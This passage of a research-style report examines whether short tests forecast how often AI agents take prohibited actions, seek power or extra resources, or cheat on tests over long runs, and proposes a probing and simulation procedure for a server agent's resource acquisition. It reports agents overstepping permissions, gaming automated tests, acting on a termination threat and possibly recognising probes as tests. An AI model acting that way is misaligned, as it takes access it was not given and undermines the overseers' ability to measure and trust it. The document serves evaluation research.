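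| Asif and colleagues, GPT-4o: a prohibited action | medium: includes misuse of privileges | 5% within 1 turn | 53% in a run of average length (14.7 turns) | 22% |
| Asif and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6: same | medium | 0% within 1 turn | 0% | 4% |
| *PropensityBench*, Claude Sonnet 4: calling a forbidden tool | medium: few scenarios concern resources | 3.6% before any pressure | 38% after 13 rounds | 12.2% |
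| *PropensityBench*, Gemini 2.0 Flash: same | medium | 3.7% before any pressure | 39% after 13 rounds | 77.8% |
| Azarm and colleagues: any of five kinds of power-seeking | near: includes resource acquisition | 1.0% of tasks of up to 5 turns | roughly 3% to 6% of tasks of 16 to 20 turns | 8.7% |

The forecast was too high in four rows and too low in three. The two *PropensityBench* models had almost the same short-test result and so almost the same forecast, but one model's long-run result was far below the forecast and the other's was far above it.

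### When most of the failures come early

The marshmallow result is the largest overestimate in the table, and the definition of the short rate may explain part of it. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the 6.2% as the share of runs that claimed "at minute 1". Their steps run from minute 0 to minute 19, so this could mean the model's first decision or its second. If it covered both, the forecast would be 47%, which is still far too high. The 17.6% is also slightly uncertain. It appears to be an average over experimental conditions, because the published count of 14,025 claims in 84,540 runs gives 16.6%.

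If 6.2% of runs ended at the first decision, the claim rate at the other 19 decisions must have averaged only about 0.7% to produce a total of 17.6%. Not all the published timings fit this pattern. The researchers give a median claim time of about 17 minutes among the runs that claimed, which would put most claims near the end. But they also report an average run length of 16.47 steps. Since 82.4% of runs lasted to the end, the average claim must have come around step 5 or earlier. The earlier timing seems more likely, because the researchers describe a sharp early burst followed by a long period of low risk.

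Much of the fall in the rate probably comes from initial differences between runs. Many prompts gave the model a persona, and telling it that it was a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of a claim at any given step by 8.65. Runs with impatient personas tended to claim early and drop out, which left mostly patient ones. When the researchers removed the personas, nearly every run lasted to the end. The models also differed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 4,545 of the 13,780 claims that the researchers classified, and GPT-4o mini made 15.

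Waiting also became more worthwhile as the marshmallow test went on, because the second marshmallow was 20 minutes away at the start and only one minute away by minute 19. The server agent's temptation could easily grow over its run instead, for example if the queue for GPUs gets longer towards the end of the month.

Jia and colleagues ran the same 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and again with a limit of ten. The number of unsafe runs rose from 78 to 89. If the rate were steady, the four-turn result would imply about 13% per turn, but the ten-turn result implies only about 2% per turn after the fourth. A forecast based on the four-turn rate would therefore have been too high. However, runs could end before the limit, and many may never have had ten turns, so the error could come from $n$, the number of turns, as much as from $p$, the rate per turn.

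Unsafe runs increased unevenly across categories. In the category for agents that let small errors build up over many steps, they rose from 22 to 28 out of 35. In the category for agents that lose sight of the original objective, they stayed at 22 out of 35. In the other 14 categories combined, they rose from 34 to 39 out of 110. Forecasting these three groups separately lowers the overall forecast only from 76% to 72%, so differences between the groups explain little of the error. Differences between individual scenarios, or between the five models, could explain more.

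Errors by the judge can also make a forecast like this too high. A language model labelled each run as safe or unsafe, and in a check on 160 runs from the main experiment, individual human labels agreed with it 78% of the time. If the judge wrongly flags one safe run in ten, whatever its length, the formula treats those false alarms as if they arose turn by turn. It then predicts false alarms in a larger share of longer runs, although the share would still be one in ten.

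Jia and colleagues also examined 170 unsafe runs and found that the first unsafe step came within the first two turns in 93 of them (54.7%). They conclude that more than half of these failures emerged before extended interaction. However, most of the study's runs had a limit of four turns. In the main experiment, 47.1% of runs were unsafe, and a constant failure rate per turn that gave this total after four turns would put 58% of the failures in the first two. The timing in these short runs therefore fits a constant rate quite well, and the evidence for a falling rate comes from the longer runs.

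### The same set-up, five times

Asif and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the set-ups differed in risk. They ran each set-up repeatedly and counted how many failed at least once. For GPT-4o, 23% of set-ups failed in a single run and 42% failed at least once in five runs. If every set-up had the same 23% chance of failing and the runs were independent, 73% would have failed at least once in five. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 3% failed in a single run and 8% failed at least once in five, compared with the 14% expected under the same assumptions.

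The shortfall probably arose because some set-ups were much riskier than others. Those set-ups would also fail early in a long run, so a constant rate per turn would predict too many failures. The agent's own past can't explain the shortfall, because an agent in one run can't see the history of another. In *APIFlow-Bench*, a constant rate also predicted too many failures in long chains of ordinary requests.

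The simulated user's behaviour accounts for some of the later failures. In the main experiment, the user could respond to what the agent had just done. When the researchers removed this ability, GPT-4o's failure rate over the whole run fell from 22% to 11%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 4% to 1%. The user has nothing to respond to in the first turn, so the one-turn rate should be about the same in both versions. GPT-4o's forecast would then be about 53%, nearly five times the 11% result. For an agent that spends the month reading scheduler messages, the version where the user can't respond to the agent's actions is probably the closer comparison.

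### What a longer test adds

The researchers measured failures after one, four and eight turns as well as at the end. For GPT-4o, the failure rates were 5%, 11% and 17%, and the final rate was 22%. Extending the three early rates to the average run of 14.7 turns gives forecasts of 53%, 35% and 29%. Longer tests gave better forecasts, but even the eight-turn test, which covered more than half of the average run, gave a forecast seven percentage points too high.

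The implied rate for GPT-4o fell from 5% in the first turn to about 2% per turn in turns two to eight and about 1% per turn after that. These figures are approximate because runs ended at different lengths. A forecaster could not have detected the decline from the first turn alone, but could have lowered the forecast after seeing the results at four and eight turns.

Even the one-turn test ranked the 13 models in the same order as their final rates, although it left some models tied. Mistral Large 3 had the highest rate at both points, 18% after one turn and 58% at the end, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 2% to 12%. A company could therefore have used the short test to choose between these models, even though the forecasts were often more than twice the final rate.

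This success may not carry over to other tests. Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and they used the same kinds of scenarios for the short and long measurements. In *PropensityBench*, later rounds added new pressure, and the models' ranking changed a great deal. A short test seems more likely to rank models correctly when the later decisions resemble the early ones.

For models that rarely fail, rounding alone can determine whether the forecast looks right. Asif and colleagues report whole percentages, so GPT-5.6 Terra's one-turn rate of 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which gives a forecast between 7% and 20%. Its final rate was 8%, within that range. Claude Opus 4.6's one-turn rate of 0% could be as high as almost 0.5%, which gives a forecast of up to 7%, so its final rate of 4% is consistent with a constant rate.

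### Runs that go wrong late

Asif and colleagues also plot when the failure occurred in 16 unsafe runs, and the timing there is very different. None failed in the first four turns. Three had failed by turn 5, eight by turn 11, 13 by turn 13, and all 16 by turn 19. An evaluator who stopped these runs after four turns would have recorded no failures and forecast none.

But the 16 runs can't be typical of the study. Across the 13 models, the average failure rate was 12% when the limit was four turns and 22% at the end, so about half of the failures should come in the first four turns. If the 16 were a random sample of the unsafe runs, the chance that none failed that early would be less than one in 100,000. The dataset contains more than 500 unsafe runs, and these 16 may come from scenarios where the prohibited action becomes possible only late. They still show that some runs look entirely safe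 for a long time, but not how common such runs are.

Late failures also occurred in the marshmallow runs. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small claimed more often at the start, then less often, and then more often again between minutes 14 and 19. An evaluator who saw the rate fall after the first few minutes and assumed it would stay low would have been wrong about these two models. The reasons that models gave for claiming also changed. In minutes 0 to 5, 42.6% of the explanations were mainly about craving the reward. In minutes 14 to 19, 16.0% were, and 19.7% were about fatigue or boredom. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that models have learned how people talk about waiting, and they don't say that the models were tired.

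*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) bears more directly on holdings. It had Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini manage simple numerical resources for 100 steps, with ten runs per model in each task. In one task, the model could collect up to 10 units per step, divided as it liked between two resources. Each extra unit of a resource earned less than the one before, and a penalty grew with the gap between the two totals.

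Suppose both totals stand at 120. Collecting five units of each resource earns about 8.2 points, while collecting ten units of one earns about 8.0 points, with a penalty of 4. By the tenth consecutive step of collecting only that resource, the reward has fallen to 4.7 points and the penalty has reached 49. The prompt listed the rewards and penalties separately after every step, which was enough information to work out that repeatedly collecting only one resource was losing points.

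Across the study's four tasks, some runs went well for all 100 steps. In many others, the model behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then pushed one quantity far past its useful level, neglected the second objective, or started repeating its own recent actions. The context window was far from full when this happened. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that some of the runaway behaviour is also a kind of self-imitation, which would make it related to the self-conditioning in the arithmetic experiments.

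Late changes like this are especially damaging to a forecast of totals. If the server agent takes only what its jobs need at the first 60 opportunities and then takes too much at each of the remaining 140, a test of the first 20 opportunities would give a rate of zero and a forecast of zero acquisitions, no matter how many times it was repeated.

However, *BioBlue* reports no rate for single decisions, so a proper comparison isn't possible. The researchers looked for patterns by reading logs. Both models are small and now old. The prompt rewarded consumption, and the models lost points when they consumed too much, so the failures may reflect a lack of skill rather than a tendency to take too much. When the task was to harvest a resource that regrew, GPT-4o mini failed by harvesting too little after letting the stock reach its maximum.

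### Long tasks on the server

The results of Azarm and colleagues are the closest to acquisition, and here the constant-rate forecast looks too low. The judge flagged 1.0% of tasks that took up to five turns and 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20. A constant rate could explain some or nearly all of this rise, depending on how many turns the tasks in each group took. If the short tasks took five turns and the long ones 16, the forecast for the long tasks is 3.2%. With averages of three and 18 turns, it is 5.9%. If the short tasks averaged two turns and the long ones 18, it is 8.6%, almost the same as the observed rate.

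In the same transcripts, the rate of cheating on the automated tests rose from 1.9% in the shortest group of tasks to 5.0% in the longest, while a constant rate per turn would predict about 6% or more. Assuming a constant rate can therefore underestimate one kind of misconduct and overestimate another in the same set of runs.

There is also an important difference from the other studies. Jia and colleagues set the maximum length in advance, but in the server tasks the model's own conduct helped to decide how long a task lasted. At least three things could connect length with power-seeking without any change in the model's rate:

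- Difficulty. The researchers allowed for the fact that some tasks are harder than others, but the same task can also go badly in one run and smoothly in another. A failed installation could both add turns and give the model a reason to seek wider permissions.
- Persistence. Because Grok-4 Fast gave up early on hard tasks, it added many clean tasks to the short group. The 1.0% rate partly reflects a model that stopped trying, so it may be too low for a model that would have continued.
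- Hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 24 of the 51 flagged tasks. When it began work that nobody had assigned, that work earned the flag and added the turns at the same time, so in these cases the excess made the task long.

Comparing how often a model sought power at each position in the conversation would be more useful for predicting a month of work. If the rate was higher in the tenth task than in the first, it would probably be changing during the session. Azarm and colleagues don't report this comparison, and it would be hard to interpret because every run contained the same ten tasks in the same order. A higher rate in the tenth task could mean that the session had changed the model or that the task itself was more likely to elicit power-seeking. Shuffling the tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

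One behaviour in the study does depend on position in the sequence of tasks. Under the termination threat, Claude Opus 4.6 went back to repair earlier tasks, which a model can't do during its first task. Evaluators using a one-task test would have measured a rate of zero, however many times they repeated it.

### A change of format can look like an effect of length

Short tests often differ from long runs in more than length. An evaluator may ask a model in a chat whether it would take another team's quota, while the deployed agent has a tool for taking it. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a change can matter by sending the same requests to eight open models under several conditions. The requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents.

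All eight models refused requests less often when they had a relevant tool and an instruction to use it than they did in conversation. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.1% of the requests in conversation but only 9.6% with the tool. For Gemma 4 12B, the rates were 93.5% and 78.0%. The two models' refusal rates in conversation were almost identical, so a conversational test would not have revealed this difference. Across all eight models, the ranking by refusal rate in conversation corresponded only weakly to the ranking with tools.

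The researchers then changed the conditions one step at a time. A system prompt that described the model as an agent without giving it tools had little effect on the refusal rate. Showing the model the tools while telling it to reply in words lowered the rate in all eight models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell to 55.1% or 39.5%, depending on the system prompt. The instruction to act lowered it further.

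Only the instructions and tools around the request changed in this comparison, while its wording stayed the same. A forecaster who compared the chat result with a long run that used tools might therefore wrongly attribute the whole difference to the length of the run. The requests were openly harmful, unlike an ordinary server job, so the effect may not be the same size for acquisition. But an evaluator who wants to measure the effect of length should at least give the model the same tools in both tests.

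### No direct test on acquisition

No published study appears to have compared how often AI agents acquire in single decisions with how much they acquire over a long run. Azarm and colleagues measured power-seeking in chains of tasks but did not test the same decisions in isolation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues measured shortcuts only in short tasks. *BioBlue* tracked what the models held over 100 steps but did not measure how often they would take too much in a single prepared decision.

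The existing numerical comparisons also test only the chance that something happens at least once, which is one of the three forecasts the server agent's owner might want. The marshmallow run ends once the agent makes a claim, and the other studies label each run or task only once for each kind of misconduct. None of them reports how many times an agent failed in a run, or how much it had at the end.

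A forecast of the average number of claims per run might have been more accurate than the forecast of how many runs would contain a claim. Suppose that each marshmallow run had its own fixed claim rate and that the model could keep claiming for all 20 steps. An average rate of 6.2% would then give 1.24 claims per run, the same as the constant-rate forecast. If only 17.6% of runs contained a claim, rather than the forecast 72%, those runs would average about seven claims each, and the forecast of the average count would still be exactly right.

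## How could a forecast for a whole run be built and checked?

To forecast the number of acquisitions, the share of runs that contain any, and the final holdings, a company needs a model of the whole run. There seems to be no published procedure for building such a model for acquisition. The procedure below is a proposal that combines methods researchers have used separately for other purposes.

### Rules fixed in advance

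Before the first run, the company should write down what each job needs, what counts as an opportunity, and how it will measure holdings. For the server agent, the need could be the number of GPUs in the job's specification. An opportunity could be any point where a job doesn't fit under the cap and the agent could get around the cap, whether or not it does. GPUs and credits are easy to count, but permissions have no natural unit. The company could value an approval right by the largest request it lets the agent approve.

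The log then has one row per opportunity. Each row records the opportunity's position in the run, whether the official route was open, the agent's holdings and earlier acquisitions, and the size and expiry date of anything the agent took.

Järviniemi and colleagues took explicit steps to avoid circular analysis, which is using the same data to choose a measure and to test it. The risk is high here because a company that revised its definition of need after reading the transcripts could make almost any forecast look accurate.

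### Probes cut from real runs

Next, the company collects some full runs, say 20, and saves the agent's context and the state of the machine at every opportunity. For each probe, it restores one of these saved states and lets the model generate its own next action. Many of the probes start from states late in a run.

Real states are better than invented ones partly because small differences in wording can have large effects. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that harmless rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

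The benchmark TASTE-Bench shows how to extract decisions from long transcripts automatically. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, built it to test whether models can tell which of two directions will work out better. They looked for decision forks in about 3,800 recorded runs of software and research agents, using two methods:

- With parallel runs, a language model reads one successful and one failed attempt at the same task and finds the point where they took different approaches.
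- With detours, it reads a single run and finds a place where the agent chose an approach, hit an observable failure and recovered with another approach.

The benchmark then shows the tested model only the history up to the fork. The first language model must quote the transcript to support each claim, and for detours a program checks the quotations and the order of events. Four other models remove questions that are too easy or have a doubtful answer. Only 502 of 4,657 candidate forks remained. When two people reviewed a sample of 100 questions, 170 of their 172 clear judgments agreed with the benchmark's answer.

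An evaluator of acquisition could extract probes in the same way, but should sample them at random from all opportunities rather than keep only those where one run acquired and another didn't. Suppose a model always declines at 90 of 100 opportunities and acquires 20% of the time at the other ten. Its overall rate is 2%, but if the evaluator kept only the opportunities where runs differed, all the probes would come from those ten and the measured rate would be 20%. The evaluator can oversample opportunities late in the run, as long as the analysis corrects for it.

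TASTE-Bench also has fairly short histories, with a median of 30 to 56 steps depending on the question type. It asks the model to choose between two written descriptions, and many models change their answer when the order is reversed. A probe that lets the model act avoids this problem.

### A rate that depends on the state of the run

The probe results can then go into a discrete-time logistic model, which estimates the chance of an event at each step from features of that step. Bogdanov and colleagues fitted one to their marshmallow runs, with a separate baseline for each of the 20 steps and coefficients for the persona and other experimental conditions. Their runs ended at the first claim, so the model didn't need a term for earlier claims. The server agent continues after it acquires, and a suitable model for it would be

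$$\ln\frac{p_{it}}{1-p_{it}} = \alpha + \beta_T\,\frac{t}{100} + \beta_H H_{it} + \beta_K K_{it} + \gamma B_{it} + u_i.$$

Here $p_{it}$ is the chance that the agent in run $i$ acquires at opportunity $t$. Each coefficient changes the odds of acquisition while the other terms stay the same:

- $\alpha$ sets the starting rate. A value of −4.6 corresponds to 1%.
- $\beta_T$ is the effect of a longer session. If it is 0.7, the odds double every 100 opportunities.
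- $\beta_H$ is the effect of holdings, with $H_{it}$ measured in units of ten excess GPUs. It would be negative if an agent with plenty of quota became less inclined to take more.
- $\beta_K$ is the effect of each earlier acquisition, where $K_{it}$ is their number.
- $\gamma$ is the effect of a blocked official route, with $B_{it}$ equal to 1 when it is blocked and 0 otherwise. In the terminal tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, blocking the route multiplied the odds by about 11, which would make $\gamma$ about 2.4.
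- $u_i$ is the run's own baseline, which allows some runs to be more acquisitive from the start.

The formula has a single slope for time because the company will probably have too few acquisitions to estimate a separate baseline for each of 200 opportunities, as Bogdanov and colleagues did for 20 steps. If each earlier acquisition doubles the odds of another, seven of them raise a 1% rate to 56%, which may be far beyond anything in the data. It is safer to cap $K$, the number of earlier acquisitions, at a small value. With a cap of 1 and no other terms, the formula reduces to the two-rate model.

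Logs alone aren't enough to estimate all of these coefficients, because runs that were acquisitive from the start also build up more acquisitions. And if every acquisition adds ten permanent GPUs, $H$ and $K$ are always equal, so no amount of logging can separate their effects.

### Branches from one saved state

The branching test proposed earlier can measure the effect of an acquisition by comparing what an agent does after acquiring and after declining from the same saved state. Researchers who train agents already use such branches to work out which steps helped an agent succeed. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) restores a software agent's environment at a chosen step, samples a different action, and lets the same model finish the task. It then estimates the value of the original action as the difference between the two final scores. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) uses a similar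 method for teams of agents and tries several alternatives at each decision. To study acquisition, the company would replace the final score with the number of acquisitions at, say, the next 20 opportunities.

The copies must match in everything that could affect later choices. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) lists three things that must match: the state of the environment, the history that the model can see, and the time remaining. It also calculates how much compute branching saves. If the shared part of a run takes $C_p$ compute and each continuation takes $C_c$, then $M$ separate runs take $M(C_p + C_c)$, while $M$ branches take $C_p + M C_c$. For 100 continuations of 20 opportunities each, starting from opportunity 150, separate runs would require running 17,000 opportunities, while branching would require 2,150.

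Ideally the model writes the acquisitive action itself. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested the effect of inserting sentences into models' written reasoning in scenarios about blackmail and whistleblowing. Sentences written by hand, by other models, or even by the same model in a different context had almost no effect on the outcome. Sentences the model had generated at that point had larger effects. A loan command copied from another run might therefore make the feedback look weaker than it is. Waiting for natural acquisitions is practical at a rate of 1%, because each sample of the decision is only one step long. At much lower rates the company may have to write the action, and it should then report those branches separately.

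The two kinds of branch should also be equally long. The company can generate many restrained actions and keep those that match the acquisitive ones in length. This seems better than padding the shorter branch, since filler text can change a model's behaviour.

One remaining difference is that an agent that borrows quota may first write that quota is the main bottleneck, and that thought stays in the context along with the record of the loan. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole step, including the thought. This is the right quantity for a forecast, but it doesn't show that deleting the record of the loan would remove the effect.

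The company can separate the effect of the text from the effect of the resource by withdrawing only the borrowed GPUs in some branches. It can also have an administrator grant ten GPUs to an agent that declined to take them. The rates in this table are invented.

| | No extra GPUs | Ten extra GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| No record of an acquisition | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Record of an acquisition | 3.0% | 1.8% |

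In this example, the record triples the odds of another acquisition and the GPUs reduce them by 40%. A company that compared only the ordinary cases, 1.0% and 1.8%, would see a modest increase and miss both effects. Its forecast would then be badly wrong for an agent whose loans lapse, because that agent keeps the record but loses the GPUs. The company should also count the opportunities in each branch, since an agent with more quota has fewer jobs that don't fit.

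Detecting a small effect by branching takes a large sample. The company needs about 100 independent continuations of each kind, counting one later decision from each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 of each.

### From probe counts to a forecast interval

With the coefficients estimated, the company can simulate full runs:

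1. Draw a set of coefficients from the range that the probe results allow, and a baseline for the run.
2. At each opportunity, calculate $p_{it}$ and decide at random whether the agent acquires.
3. If it does, draw the size of the acquisition from the sizes in the real runs.
4. Update the holdings, the number of acquisitions and the opportunities still to come, including any loans that lapse.
5. Repeat the whole run 10,000 times and record the totals.

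A simple case doesn't even need the simulation. Suppose the server agent acquires in 10 of 1,000 probes with a clean record and in 10 of 200 probes from branches after a first acquisition. The estimated rates are 1% and 5%. With $K$ capped at 1, the fitted model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -4.60 + 1.65\,\min(K, 1).$$

The two-rate formula predicts an average of 6.5 acquisitions over 200 opportunities. But both rates are uncertain. If every value of each rate was equally plausible before the test, the clean-record rate now follows a Beta(11, 991) distribution and the later rate follows a Beta(11, 191) distribution. Averaging over these distributions and over chance variation within the run gives the last row of the table.

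| Forecast for 200 opportunities | Mean count | 90% interval | Chance of more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, from the clean-record probes | 2.2 | 0 to 5 | 0.02% |
| Two rates, treated as exactly 1% and 5% | 6.5 | 0 to 13 | 18% |
| Two rates, with their uncertainty | 7.2 | 0 to 16 | 25% |

If each acquisition adds ten permanent GPUs, the company should expect between 0 and 160 excess GPUs, with a one-in-four chance of more than 100. Under the constant-rate forecast, an excess of more than 100 is practically impossible. More probes would narrow the interval only a little, from 0–16 acquisitions towards 0–13. Most of the width comes from luck, especially the timing of the first acquisition.

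### How many probes a clean result takes

Some companies will want to show that acquisition is unlikely to happen at all. If $q$ is the highest acceptable chance of any acquisition in a run with $n$ opportunities, rearranging the earlier 95% upper limit for a clean test gives the number of independent probes they need:

$$m = n\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

For 200 opportunities and a 10% limit, $m$ is about 5,700. A 50% limit requires 865 probes, and a 1% limit requires almost 60,000. If the agent acquires in one of the probes, the 10% limit requires about 9,000.

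The company could show the same thing with 29 clean full runs, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 5%. Those runs contain 5,800 opportunities, so using probes doesn't reduce the number of opportunities needed. Probes may still be cheaper, because they skip the hours of work between opportunities. But the full-run test assumes only that the runs are independent of one another, not that the rate is constant or that choices within a run are independent. If a full run isn't much more expensive than 200 probes, the company should probably do the full runs.

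### Finding rare acquisitions with fewer samples

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate the probability of rare model behaviour without waiting for it to appear by chance. Each could help with a different part of the forecast.

Jones and colleagues estimate how likely a model is to behave badly in unusually tempting situations. They sample each query many times to estimate its probability $p$ of producing the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to the worst query in a much larger set. To do this, they give each query a score of $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share scoring above $\psi$ falls roughly in a straight line as $\psi$ rises, and they extend that line. They tested the method on multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration, with up to 90,000 system prompts in the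 larger set. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler statistical model. A company with thousands of server agents could use the method to estimate how tempting its worst opportunity will be, but the method isn't reliable if an agent's own acquisitions make its later situations unlike the tested ones.

Importance sampling uses a second model that misbehaves more often. Angell and colleagues made such models by altering the original model's activations. They sampled answers from the altered model, then weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This weighting makes the average correct for the original model. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in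 10,000.

This could reduce the compute needed for single probes, but it is much harder to use for whole runs. If the altered model is 1.25 times as likely as the original to take each of 50 steps, the correction factor for the run is about 1 in 70,000. A few runs with much larger factors can then dominate the estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* and train the altered model to limit it. They estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion, but only in text from GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. These methods also need access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

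Splitting seems the most promising approach for the upper tail of holdings. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains, it breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does this with events of increasing severity. For the server agent, the levels could be 30, 60 and 100 excess GPUs. Suppose 20 of 100 runs reach 30 GPUs. The company saves the state of each at that moment and starts 100 continuations from those states, of which 15 reach 60. It does the same again, and 10 of 100 reach 100 GPUs. The estimated chance is

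$$0.20 \times 0.15 \times 0.10 = 0.3\%.$$

The company would expect to see this about once in 300 ordinary runs. The estimate is still rough because many of the continuations share the same few ancestors.

The gains depend on a good measure of progress. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) split partly written answers in a similar way, giving each copy a weight that keeps the estimate correct on average. In one test with toxic stories, their best measure of progress made the method about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. The method was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling when progress was measured only by how toxic the story was so far, and worse still when answers were grouped at random. Excess GPUs might also be a poor measure, because an agent with an approval right and no extra GPUs may be closer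 to 100 than one that has borrowed 30.

### Checking the forecast on runs it hasn't used

The company should set aside some whole runs, perhaps 30, and make its forecast before anyone looks at them. If it set aside individual opportunities instead, the model could learn a run's baseline from some of its opportunities and appear to predict the rest.

The company can then compare the predicted and observed distributions of the count and of final holdings, along with the share of runs that contain any acquisition. A correct 90% interval should contain about 27 of the 30 results. The chance that it would contain 23 or fewer is less than 3%, so a result that low would be good evidence that the interval is too narrow. The company should test the constant-rate forecast in the same way. If the more complicated model doesn't give the observed results a higher probability on average, the company has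 no reason to use it.

Thirty runs give little information about the upper tail. If 5% of runs exceed some limit, there is a 21% chance that none of the 30 will. The company would need about 300 runs to expect three examples of an outcome that happens in one run in 100. An estimate from splitting would therefore remain mostly unchecked at the levels where it is most useful.

### Where the procedure could fail

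The model might recognise a probe as a test. Restoring real states should help, but a clock that jumps back three weeks could reveal the restoration. One check is to restore a random sample of saved states without edits and see whether the model acquires as often as it did in the original runs. If it acquired at 1% of opportunities in the runs but only 0.3% in the probes, something about the restoration is changing its behaviour. This check can't detect a model that treats the full runs as tests too, which only logs from real deployment could show.

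Some branches may also start from states that no real run reaches, such as one where an administrator has given the agent 400 extra GPUs at opportunity 10. The logistic model will still accept such states as input, so the company should compare each artificial state with the range of holdings and histories in its real runs and give little weight to those far outside it.

Repeated probes of one state aren't independent. If the company samples each state $k$ times and the results have correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size is roughly

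$$\frac{m}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

With ten samples per state and a correlation of 0.2, the number of probes needed rises from 5,700 to about 16,000. Adding new states is therefore more useful than sampling the same ones again. The company should also spread the probes over time, in case those launched together give similar results. For the same reason, Zhao treated runs as separate batches only if they started more than an hour apart.

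A judge's errors matter more as the true acquisition rate falls. In *SysAdmin*, the judge wrongly flagged about 0.4% of harmless tasks. At that rate, 5,700 harmless probes would produce about 23 false alarms, and people would have to check every one. Missed acquisitions are harder to notice. If a judge catches only half of them, the company needs twice as many clean probes to support the same claim. The company could estimate the miss rate by planting known acquisitions in transcripts, including subtle ones such as a permission that the agent never returned.

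Forecasts are least reliable for runs longer than any the company has observed. Suppose that in the fitted model the odds of acquisition triple over 200 opportunities, the length of the longest observed run. Extending that trend to 600 opportunities multiplies the odds by 27, which raises a 1% rate to 21%. But the real rate could level off after opportunity 200, and probes from the existing runs couldn't detect that. The company can test this kind of extrapolation by fitting the model to the first 100 opportunities and predicting the next 100. Even if those predictions are accurate, only a run of at least 600 opportunities can provide direct evidence about the rate at opportunity 600.
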